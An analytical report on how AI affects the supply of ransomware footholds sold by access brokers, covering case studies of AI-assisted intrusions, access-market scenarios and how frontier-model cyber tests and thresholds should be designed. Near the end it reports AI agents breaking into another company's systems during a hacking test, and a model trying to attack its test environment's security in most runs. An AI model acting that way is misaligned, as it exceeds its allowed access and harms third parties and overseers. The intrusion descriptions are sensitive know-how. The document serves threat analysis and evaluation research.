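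Victims and investigators disagree even about how attackers got in, which is much easier to establish than whether they used AI. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), victims blamed malicious email or phishing for half of all incidents and exploited flaws for 18%. S-RM, a consultancy that responds to incidents, found that the main way in was remote access without a second proof of identity, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Verizon put exploited flaws first, at 31% of breaches of all kinds, according to Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). These sources cover different groups of victims, which explains some of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

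Other answers in the Semperis survey are surprising too. For example, 19% of victims said that attackers had physically intruded. This does happen, as when members of the Silent Ransom group walked into law firms, but 19% would be a remarkably high rate for a crime mostly committed from another country.

For Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), victims answered a different question, and 65% thought AI had made the attack more effective. Neither that figure nor the 84% distinguishes between AI used to get in and AI used afterwards. A victim whose attacker used AI only to write the ransom note could truthfully answer yes in both surveys.

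## How footholds are produced and which steps AI speeds up

Brokers need a steady flow of break-ins, and their work resembles a production line with seven steps. Speeding up one step produces more footholds only if the others can keep pace, so AI can greatly increase the supply of access only if it removes whatever limits brokers' output today.

| Step | What limits output without AI | Was older automation enough? |
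|---|---|---|
| Find candidates | Most systems and stolen passwords are useless to a broker | For devices, yes; for passwords and people, partly |
| Get in | Passwords fail, exploits don't fit and staff refuse | For guessing passwords, yes; otherwise partly |
| Confirm that the access works | Some apparent successes are false | Mostly |
| Identify the victim | Someone has to work out who owns the system and what it's worth | No |
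| Raise privilege | Each network presents a different problem | Only on badly run networks |
| Keep the access alive | Companies change passwords, patch flaws and remove intruders | Partly |
| Advertise and sell | Buyers need a reason to trust the seller | No |

Some brokers skip the fifth step and sell an ordinary employee's login. The first two steps depend heavily on where the foothold comes from, but the later ones are much the same.

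### What incident data show about ways in

Most footholds come from passwords stolen by malware, guessed or reused passwords, flaws in internet-facing devices, or staff tricked into helping. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) is the best available guide to how often intruders use each route, although its categories don't match these four.

In 2025, attackers most often got in through valid accounts without multifactor login (43.9% of incidents) and exploited flaws (24.6%). Exposed services, or systems that companies left open to the internet, accounted for 7.0%. Mass password guessing, malicious pages pushed up the search results, and deception of staff each accounted for 5.3%.

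The largest category shows which protection was missing, not how the intruder got the password. Malware may have stolen it, an employee may have typed it into a fake login page, or the intruder may have guessed it. Elsewhere in the report, Rapid7 describes the 43.9% as incidents with "missing or lax" multifactor login, which is broader still. So the figure doesn't show how much of the supply comes from infostealers.

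Weak or missing multifactor login ranked first among intruders' routes in for nine of the twelve quarters that Rapid7 compared, a period that began well before AI agents could carry out an intrusion. Intruders were already using this route in large numbers, so AI has less room to improve on it than its recent progress might suggest.

### Sorting stolen passwords

An infostealer takes saved passwords and session tokens from a computer, and criminals sell the data from each computer as a "log". According to Rapid7, a log costs $10 on average.

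At that price, raw passwords are plentiful, and a broker's difficulty is finding the few that give access to a company. A log from a teenager's gaming computer is worthless to someone selling that access, while one from an accountant who works at home may contain a VPN login. Access sold for an average of $439 in early 2026, so a broker who bought logs at random would need a saleable foothold from at least one in 43 to cover the cost of the logs.

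Ordinary software can do some of the sorting, for example by searching for the addresses of companies' login pages. It is worse at working out which company an obscure address belongs to, or whether an account has unusual privileges. A language model can read thousands of such records and make a reasonable guess about each.

At least one criminal already uses AI for similar work. The DFIR Report describes an operation called Bissa scanner, apparently run by one person, which broke into many systems, collected passwords and keys, and checked whether they worked. The operator then used an AI-enabled workflow to help sort the results. The passwords and keys came from exploited systems, not infostealers, but sorting them is much the same problem. The case is good evidence that AI can do this step, but it doesn't show how many more footholds AI produces.

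AI helps less with the other limits on this source. Someone still has to infect the computers, and stolen passwords go out of date. If a company requires a second proof of identity and the stolen session has expired, the broker can't use the log to get in, however well it is sorted.

### Guessed passwords and the FortiGate campaign

Software has been guessing passwords for decades. In July 2026, researchers at SOCRadar recovered the tools behind an operation that guessed passwords for WordPress websites and held 2.1 million credentials. SOCRadar's *WP Botnet Master* (2026) traces the server to a student on a paid cybercrime course, though the researchers had expected a skilled attacker. With teaching and ready-made tools, a beginner can evidently run an operation of this size.

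AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that used AI to help break into FortiGate firewalls. The attackers had low to medium skill and were probably after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they got into more than 600 devices in more than 55 countries, an average of at least 15 a day.

The attackers searched the internet for firewall management pages that companies had left exposed, then tried commonly reused passwords on those that didn't require a second proof of identity. They didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. This is probably the attack that GAO summarised. There must be fewer victims than compromised firewalls, because AWS found groups of firewalls that seemed to belong to the same organisation or service provider.

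The intruders used at least two commercial AI services. AI wrote much of their software, including programs that read the firewalls' settings, connected to victims' VPNs and mapped the networks behind them. It also drew up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. AWS writes that this many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

AI mainly made up for skills this group lacked. A competent broker would gain much less from it at this step, because they could already have written or bought a program to try common passwords on exposed devices. AWS judges that a campaign of this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the whole operation, but less so for the password guessing alone, given the WordPress student's project.

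Getting into a firewall also gave the intruders its settings files, which contained a map of the network and passwords for VPN users and administrators. They could therefore turn one guessed password into several working accounts, much like those that brokers advertise.

After that, the intruders' results were uneven. They took over the Active Directory of several organisations and copied complete databases of scrambled passwords. In at least one case, the domain administrator's password was either reused from the firewall or weak. But the intruders' own notes record repeated failures where companies had patched the software or closed the route the AI's plan relied on. They could run the commands the AI suggested but struggled when something unexpected happened, and they usually moved on to an easier victim.

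AWS doesn't say how many organisations the group took over, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 600 devices. The campaign also ended two months before any model finished The Last Ones, and a similar group using a current agent might get past many of the obstacles that stopped this one. The entry step would probably change less, because it depends on companies choosing weak passwords, which a better model can't influence.

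### Finding flaws and fitting exploits to devices

AI could add more footholds through security flaws than through any other source, because it can find new flaws as well as help attackers exploit known ones. Rapid7 counted 146 serious flaws that were both published and exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The number of serious flaws published rose much less, from about 16,200 to just over 18,100. Attackers exploited under 1% of them in either year.

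They also seem to be moving faster. Among flaws that the US government added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the year of publication, the median delay before listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. (This is the time until officials listed a flaw, and the first attack may have come earlier.)

Another of Rapid7's figures is less persuasive. The number of flaws with a very high predicted chance of exploitation but no known attacks fell from 338 to 65, and Rapid7 concludes that attackers now use such flaws almost immediately. But this group shrank by 273, while the number of exploited flaws rose by only 75. Rapid7 also reports that average prediction scores fell sharply in 2025, which probably explains much of the group's decline.

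British authorities have seen AI increase the number of known software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Linux kernel developers alone patched more than a thousand in one month. As of 3 November, officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. A flaw gives attackers a foothold only if someone builds an attack that works reliably on the systems companies run.

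Attackers often have trouble gaining a foothold. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a criminal's exposed server held lists of 1.4 million websites to attack. One research team confirmed that 25,195 of them, about 1.8%, had been compromised. The criminal tried one flaw in the website software Joomla on more than 560,000 targets and succeeded on 77, roughly one in 7,300.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

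In October 2026, a pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell seemed ideal for criminals. They affected PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that other researchers, at the firm Calif, later used AI to help build working attacks from the two PHP2Shell flaws.

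The PHP Foundation released patches for PHP2Shell on 21 October. Attackers had already been trying to exploit it for four days, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and mass attempts began shortly after the release. A day later, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts.

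Experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that most of the published attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Sophos withdrew an early report of a successful attack, and Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement that linked the flaws to a breach at a European government agency.

By 26 October there was still no sign of mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory's decoy systems had received more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Another researcher recorded 35 successes, but on decoys he had set up to make the attack easy.

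That wasn't the whole story, because a real campaign had already taken place. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes findings that the security firm Dream published a few days later. A suspected Chinese group had used the flaws to break into firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The group started with a search engine for internet-connected devices and narrowed down the results:

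| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found by the search engine | About 19,000 |
| Left after a first selection | About 5,000 |
| In four chosen countries and suitable for the exploit | 240 |
| Compromised | 24 |
| Attacked further by hand | 2 |

Older automation was enough for the search. The hard part was adapting the attack to this make of firewall and combining it with a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control. The group had to do this only once for each version of the device, rather than once for each victim, and the result worked on one in ten of the final targets.

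The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attack as AI-assisted. Dream found that the group had installed Claude Code and used two Chinese AI services, DeepSeek and Kimi. These findings don't show how much of the exploit AI wrote, or whether the group could have carried out the attack without it.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, identifies the firewall maker as Palo Alto Networks. By 30 October, attackers had not compromised any WordPress site through the flaws, although more than 22.6 million exposed systems of all kinds were potentially vulnerable. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, had seen at least six succeed.

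The danger continued after October. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same route. Mass exploitation doesn't seem to have followed, and by 3 December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

The case is good evidence against the idea that AI can turn any widespread flaw into millions of footholds within days. It is weaker evidence that AI can't do so at all, because many organisations patched quickly and the best exploit may never have reached criminals. The security firm Trail of Bits built an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary systems under load, but kept it private. If criminals had obtained something equally reliable before the patches, they might have gained many more footholds in October.

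Attackers can also use AI on flaws that are already known. Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes Chinese-speaking intruders who broke into web servers around the world through publicly known flaws. They used AI to look for targets, automate exploits, check results and keep their access. For a broker, a known flaw in a popular VPN gateway may be better than a new one in PHP, because vulnerable gateways are similar and each leads straight into a company's network.

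### Deceiving staff

Criminals could send millions of phishing emails long before language models existed, but researching each target and writing fluently in several languages took more time. Rapid7 finds that AI has made such messages faster to produce and more personalised, especially in foreign languages and when attackers impersonate a known brand.

A click on a phishing email does not necessarily give the attacker access. A broker who will accept any company as a target may also do well enough with generic emails and have little need for personalized ones.

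Phone calls are different because a human caller can deceive only one person at a time and has to respond to unexpected questions. Rapid7 describes attackers who talked help-desk staff into letting them past multifactor login. An AI that did this as well as a good caller could hold hundreds of conversations at once. Rapid7's figures don't show how much of this deception already involves AI, so AI-assisted calls could be either a small part of the supply of footholds or a fast-growing one.

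### Turning a way in into something to sell

Confirming that access works is usually simple. A program can try a password and record the result, as Bissa scanner did. AI helps mainly when a server's response is ambiguous or an exploit seems to have worked but hasn't.

Identifying the victim takes more judgement. A list of compromised firewalls may show only internet addresses, which can belong to a phone company or hosting provider instead of the firm using the device. The suspected spies described by Dream found that two of the 24 firewalls they had compromised belonged to a government-affiliated network, and concentrated on those. On the other 22, they only left webshells, small programs that would let them return later. A broker would also have examined those 22 and perhaps sold access to them.

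AI is well suited to this work. It can read a firewall's settings, the names of computers and a few documents, then look up the company and estimate its revenue. A wrong guess does the broker little harm. A skilled broker with hundreds of entries to get through may save more time by using AI here than at any other step.

Raising privilege used to require an expert to work on each network. AI tests that start inside a network measure much the same skill, so their results are also relevant to brokers. If a model can get from an employee's login to control of the domain, a broker could use it to upgrade footholds before selling them. Each foothold would then be worth more and leave the buyer with less to do, though the number of footholds would not increase.

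Upgrading a foothold also risks discovery, which would make it worthless, and those tests mostly leave this risk out. Dream's group attacked two firewalls further, and one of them crashed and never came back online. A broker who already has a saleable login may sensibly go no further into the network and let the buyer take the risk.

Software can check regularly whether a foothold still works, and AI could add a second way in or find a new password when the first one fails. But companies decide when to change passwords and replace devices. In the case of the exposed server, SOCRadar counted just over 5,700 active webshells, while the other team counted 25,195 compromised sites. The two teams counted different things, but some of the gap may well be access that had already stopped working.

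AI helps least with the last step, selling the access. It can answer customers at any hour, but a new seller, like a new buyer, still lacks a history that others trust. Many well-written offers from strangers might even make customers more suspicious of all such offers.

### When one step speeds up

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals. How many more footholds a broker could produce with AI depends on which step is slowest.

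Suppose a broker works 40 hours a week and has software that supplies 300 working logins. It takes ten minutes to identify each victim. One login in ten is worth selling, and preparing and selling it takes two hours. The broker can sell about 11 footholds a week. If AI did all the identification, that would rise to 20. If AI also halved the time needed for preparation and sale, the broker would have time for 40, but only 30 of the 300 logins are worth selling. (All these numbers are invented.)

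In this example, AI almost triples the broker's output, but can't raise it further without more logins. A less skilled broker could gain far more. Someone who couldn't write the software that produces the 300 logins would have nothing to sell without AI, which could provide the whole production process, as it nearly did for the FortiGate group.

Recent British evidence fits this pattern of faster attacks on known weaknesses. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers ran automated hacking software, originally made for security testers, using cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found no new weaknesses among those the attackers exploited. According to Faisal (2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven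 Attacks*), some of these attacks left footholds that a person or an AI agent could use later.

The NCSC's warning gives no number of footholds, and part of the rise could come from organisations getting better at recognising AI. The warning is consistent with the agency's statement three weeks earlier that exploitation had not risen in line with the discovery of flaws, because attackers can do more with old weaknesses while most newly found ones go unused.

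Old weaknesses can run out, though. If AI lets brokers try common passwords on every exposed firewall in a week instead of a year, they will find the vulnerable ones sooner, but there won't be more of them to find. After that, the supply depends on how quickly companies make new mistakes and how many brokers are competing for the same victims. A new flaw in a popular device, by contrast, makes many companies vulnerable at once, including some with good passwords, until they install the patch.

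## What a larger supply of footholds would do to prices and attacks

AI may help brokers produce many more footholds, but a foothold leads to an attack only if someone uses it. That person needs the time and skill to take over the network, negotiate with the victim and launder the money. The number of attacks depends on both the supply of footholds and the number of people who can do all this.

### Ten times the footholds

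Suppose brokers produce 1,000 usable footholds a month and their customers can carry through 700 attacks. Buyers take the 700 footholds they like best, and the other 300 go stale. If AI raises the supply to 10,000 and changes nothing else, there are still 700 attacks. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Usable footholds a month | Attacks buyers can carry through | Actual attacks | Footholds left over |
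|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 700 | 700 | 9,300 |
| 1,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 7,900 |

With 9,300 footholds left over, brokers would undercut one another until the price of a foothold fell close to the cost of producing it. If AI instead helped only with takeover, tripling buyers' capacity while the supply stayed at 1,000, buyers would compete for too few footholds and the price would rise.

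A larger supply also lets buyers choose richer victims. Suppose one foothold in ten is at a rich company, and an attack earns an average of $100,000 there and $10,000 elsewhere. With 1,000 footholds, buyers attack the 100 rich companies and 600 others, and earn $16 million. With 10,000, they can attack 700 rich companies and earn $70 million. The criminals' income more than quadruples with the same number of victims. This assumes that rich companies are no harder to take over than others and that buyers can identify them, although listings often misstate revenue.

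Buyers could increase their capacity by choosing footholds with higher privileges, which would let them finish each attack sooner. If the average attack took half as long, the same people could carry out 1,400 a month. Cheaper access might attract new buyers too, but probably not many, because even amateurs can already afford it.

A little evidence suggests that people who can use footholds have been scarcer than footholds. VULONE's *Your Network Was Already On Sale* describes a seller called Pwnstar who claimed to have access to the networks of several companies with revenues above $1 billion, and who was advertising for penetration testers and "post exploit hackers" to work on them. This is only one seller's boast, and the priced listings in the study date from 2021 to early 2024, before AI could do much of the work Pwnstar was hiring for.

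Victims' reluctance to pay may also limit attacks. The security firm GuidePoint handled 18 ransom negotiations in the third quarter of 2025 and 29 a year later, according to Hinton. Half of the first group paid an average of $240,000, and about six of the second group paid an average of $321,000. Total payments therefore fell from roughly $2.2 million to $1.9 million, even though there were more cases. The sample is tiny, but Coveware also argues that mass data theft is becoming less effective. It estimates that close to a quarter of victims paid in the first such campaign by the CL0P gang, in 2021. If few of the extra victims pay, newcomers drawn in by cheap access may not stay.

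### Four possible outcomes

Brokers might sell cheap access openly to newcomers. Prices would then fall, and public listings would increase because sellers have to advertise to reach strangers. The number of victims would rise only if the newcomers could finish their attacks.

They would probably rely on agentic offensive frameworks, the automated hacking software behind the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026. The user sets a goal, and the framework uses an AI model to plan the steps, run the tools and choose what to try next. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports the Italian cybersecurity agency's view that frameworks give less experienced attackers a reach they rarely had before. In the attacks the agency observed, one framework ran six AI agents at once and compromised large numbers of systems within hours.

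The frameworks are free, but criminals are still learning to run them. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors and offering to work unpaid to learn. He is watching for hosted services that would run the software for a fee, which could help newcomers the way ransomware as a service helped affiliates.

Ransomware groups might instead use AI to make their own footholds. Brokers would lose customers, so prices and listings would fall, while the number of victims could stay level or rise. In Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report*, exploited external services accounted for 28% of ransomware cases with a known way in during the third quarter of 2026, up from 14%. The increase would fit groups breaking in for themselves, but brokers exploit the same services, so the figure doesn't show who broke in. The callers who target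 law firms are a clearer case of attackers who don't need brokers, since Coveware warns that they find partners' phone numbers on the firms' own websites.

Brokers might also use AI to carry out attacks themselves. A broker who does this gives up the same price for a foothold that a buyer pays, so both break even at about one successful takeover in 29. The true threshold is higher, partly because the broker also has to negotiate and runs a greater risk of arrest. Still, the incentive is strong. Brokers would presumably keep their best footholds and sell the rest, so listings would fall and good access would become scarce and expensive. The number of victims would rise because more people could finish an attack.

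In the fourth outcome, defenders limit the supply of footholds. Companies patch faster, their own AI finds intruders sooner, and brokers use up the existing stock of weak systems. Access would become more expensive, and brokers would post fewer listings. The number of victims would level off or fall, perhaps after a rush to exploit the old weaknesses.

Defenders can reduce the supply by ending footholds sooner, even if they prevent no break-ins. Brokers who gain 10,000 footholds a month have about 10,000 at any one time if each lasts 30 days, but about 1,000 if each lasts three days. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants companies to do something like this, using software that automatically revokes stolen credentials and isolates affected systems, with staff reviewing the response afterwards.

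That may take a while. According to Martin, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* points out that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a defender's agent could shut down the payroll by mistake, while an attacker's agent loses little by guessing wrong. The NCSC also expects a lasting divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. Brokers who accept any victim could keep targeting the vulnerable ones.

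| Outcome | Price of basic access | Public listings | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sales to newcomers | Down | Up | Up, if newcomers can finish attacks |
| Groups bypass brokers | Down | Down | Level or up |
| Brokers attack for themselves | Down for leftovers, up for the best | Down | Up |
| Defenders hold supply down | Up | Down | Level or down |

### Prices, listings and victims

Basic access became much cheaper between early 2023 and early 2026, and public listings fell by about 40% between early 2025 and early 2026. In *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*, Hinton (2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler counted 7,366 victims named on leak sites in the year to March 2026, only 3% fewer than the year before. The ten groups that leaked the most data, however, took almost four times as much as in the previous year. Cheaper access and more stolen data without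 more victims is roughly what we would expect from the example of the 10,000 footholds, although Zscaler also suggests better tools as a cause.

The number of victims then rose. Pogorelec reports ZeroFox's finding that ransomware and extortion groups claimed about 718 victims a month from January to October 2026, up from roughly 573 a month in 2025. The average was about 790 from July to September, and the October total was 852. These figures imply about 660 a month in the first half of 2026, fewer than the roughly 700 a month in late 2025. Most of the increase therefore came from July onward, well after prices and listings fell.

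Other firms also found a record third quarter. GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims and ZeroFox 2,381. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Check Point's count as 2,830 and reports that more groups were active. More groups could mean that newcomers or former brokers have started their own operations, or only that existing affiliates have split up under new names. The counts rely on the criminals' own claims, and ZeroFox expects exaggerated claims to become routine in 2027.

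### Japan's 830 reports

The most dramatic figures come from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, whose *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* counts companies' reports of actual or possible personal data leaks caused by unauthorised access. The commission received 166 reports in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, when the daily rate was about five times September's. Those 16 days brought two-thirds as many reports as the whole previous fiscal year, which had 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

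The 830 reports may represent fewer than 830 break-ins, because a company and its contractor may both report the same incident. An attack on one large supplier could therefore produce many reports. The commission also counts reports by the month they arrive, so some of the break-ins may have happened earlier. On the other hand, the figures leave out financial and telecoms firms. Double reporting could explain the fivefold jump only if it had become far more common in October, so attacks probably did increase.

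Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The PHP2Shell flaws can't have been responsible, because the first known attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, the day after the count ended. The reports don't show whether the attackers bought access or later extorted anyone.

### The official warnings

The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but some of that rise may come from existing attackers switching to AI, in which case the total number of attacks could have grown much less. The NCSC also finds that frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may notice a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of others.

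American agencies are equally vague about numbers. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments, police and critical infrastructure since at least October, but it named no victims and gave no count, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents, but its alert doesn't separate attempts from break-ins. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that such frameworks increase the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes tried, while the techniques stay the same.

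Two campaigns show how attempts and successes can differ. A Chinese group called Vapor Panda used the ARTEX framework against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them, under 5%. Another group linked to the Chinese state, Storm-0940, tried to log in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. Both groups made their own footholds, but this isn't good evidence that criminals are abandoning brokers, because spies with particular targets could seldom rely on brokers anyway.

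ARTEX has spread widely since its release in July. The Hacker News reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were exposed on the internet between June and late November. Most appeared after the software was removed from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Some belong to researchers and security testers. If one in ten belonged to an extortionist who completed one attack a month, these extortionists would claim about 840 victims a month, almost as many as all the groups ZeroFox tracks claimed in October. Unless they extort victims without using leak sites, most ARTEX users must be failing at extortion or using the software for something else.

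### Why the signs fit several outcomes

Cheap access is evidence against a shortage of footholds only if its quality has not fallen. If most access sold for under $500 barely works, good footholds could be scarce even as the average price falls. Domain administrator accounts still cost about $8,000. That price could reflect a shortage of good access, brokers keeping their best footholds, or steady demand for control of a domain.

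The fall in public listings is evidence against open sales to newcomers. It is consistent with groups bypassing brokers or brokers carrying out attacks themselves, but also with brokers selling as much as before through private channels. The rise in claimed victims fits every outcome except a successful defence, and it could happen even then if attackers are rushing to use old weaknesses before they run out. The official warnings mostly show that attackers are using AI, which could happen in any of the four outcomes.

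The evidence so far probably best fits groups bypassing brokers or brokers carrying out their own attacks. These are hard to tell apart because both would lead to fewer listings, cheap access in those that remain, and more victims. Several outcomes could also occur together, with brokers using their best footholds themselves, selling the worst to beginners, and losing some old customers who no longer need brokers.

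In 2025, 30% of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's figures began with another group's foothold. If that share rises in the next yearly figures, sales and partnerships are probably growing, while a fall would suggest that more attackers carry out the whole attack themselves. To find out whether those attackers used to be brokers, investigators would need arrests, leaked chats or a seller's name turning up in a ransomware case.

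### Who would start inside

If cheap access went on open sale, a test that starts inside a network would match the position of many more attackers, including amateurs with a few hundred dollars. They would mostly start with the weakest footholds, though, and some would pay for access that no longer worked.

If ransomware groups bypassed brokers, fewer attackers could count on getting in. The test would still apply to what a group does after breaking in, but the group's chance of getting in would depend on its AI and its target.

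Brokers who carry out attacks themselves would closely match the test's starting point. They already hold footholds and have mostly left the takeover to others, so AI that can do the takeover would give them what they lack. They can also keep attacking if an agent's mistakes lose them some footholds, because they have others.

If defenders limited the supply of footholds, only attackers who can pay high prices or have a reliable partner would still get them. The others would have to break in themselves, so AI's help with entry would matter more.

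An attacker who needs one particular victim would gain only a little if the supply of footholds grew tenfold. Assuming 300,000 possible victims, as before, the chance that access to a given company goes on sale within a year would rise from about 0.5% to 5% for public listings, and from about 3% to 25% for private offers. Both chances would be lower for a well-defended company, because the extra footholds would come mostly from companies with weak passwords and unpatched devices.

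## Choosing a starting point that fits the attacker in question

Testers can decide which attacker a test is about and start the AI where that attacker would start, even though they can't know how the access market will change.

### Six attackers and where they start

| Attacker | Fitting start | Mistake made by another start |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate who buys access | The login or machine on sale, with the privileges in the listing | Starting outside counts break-ins the affiliate can skip |
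| Newcomer without contacts | Outside, with public tools and no chosen victim | Starting inside overstates success and misses any help with entry |
| Group set on one target | Outside that organisation or at one of its suppliers | Starting inside assumes that someone was selling access to it |
| State service | Outside, with months to spend and perhaps an unknown flaw in hand | A bought login and a one-day limit understate what it can do |
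| Insider | An employee's real account, machine and knowledge | A bare hacking machine removes the insider's main advantages |
| AI acting without a human attacker | The accounts, tools and connections that its job gives it | An order to attack assumes that the AI would try |

A test about newcomers should include the search for a victim. If the testers supply the address of a company they know to be vulnerable, they have done part of the newcomer's work.

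Most tests and risk thresholds fit state services poorly. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body of AI developers, notes that the developers' thresholds mainly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded ones. A service that can already break into most of its targets might gain little from AI on any one target, but a lot from using it to run ten operations with the staff it now needs for one. A success rate on a single network would not measure that second gain.

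The last attacker in the table appeared in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when AI agents working on ExploitGym, a hacking test, broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Like the agents in the incident, the models started in a test environment with instructions to write exploits.

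That test measures whether the AI is willing to attack. A cyber range can't measure this because the testers tell the AI to attack. They set the chance that it tries at 100%, as they do with the chance of getting in when they start the AI inside the network.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

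An assumed-breach test alone can't show that a model meets the second condition if "end-to-end" includes getting in, which is the natural reading. The condition also requires a hardened target and a novel strategy. The Last Ones has no defenders, so even a perfect score there wouldn't be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's results in Zero Energy come much closer, but a configuration error helped it get in. OpenAI can still combine such a result with separate evidence of entry, since its framework allows "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

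Failure from inside is more informative, because a model that can't take over a network when given a foothold will usually fail from outside as well. But a model that breaks in by itself might land on an administrator's computer, which is a better start than many tests provide, and some attacks don't need a takeover. The model might also have succeeded with better supporting software, and OpenAI treats any one attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them.

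Even a clear failure would rule out only the second condition, because a model that is very bad at moving around a network could still reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached Critical. The results it described were about finding flaws and building exploits in browsers and operating systems, and did not include any tests on a network range.

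A strong result from inside a network could justify the first of the two announcements, and the precautions that came with it, but the second required more proof.

Assumed breach fits the High level better. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI describes the danger as more attacks of existing kinds, which an affiliate with dozens of purchased logins could cause, for example. But if the bottleneck is getting into the network, a test that starts inside wouldn't show whether a model removes it.

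Another part of OpenAI's framework supports counting purchased access as something attackers already have. OpenAI tracks a risk only if attackers couldn't have produced the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. Brokers were already selling access then, so the 2021 baseline should include a foothold for affiliates but not for newcomers, who couldn't have bought one.

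### Google's threshold and the cost of each stage

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical level for hacking, called Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lists a Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which the current framework no longer has.)

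This threshold concerns uplift, so a success rate from inside a network can't show by itself that a model has reached it. Google would also need to estimate how often the same attackers would succeed without AI, how many of them there are and how much damage each could do. Finding no uplift from inside the network doesn't show that the model is below the threshold either, because the AI might help attackers get in.

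Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. An assumed-breach result could reasonably trigger an alert, since an alert only leads to further analysis. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's finding that this model, now superseded, had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level.

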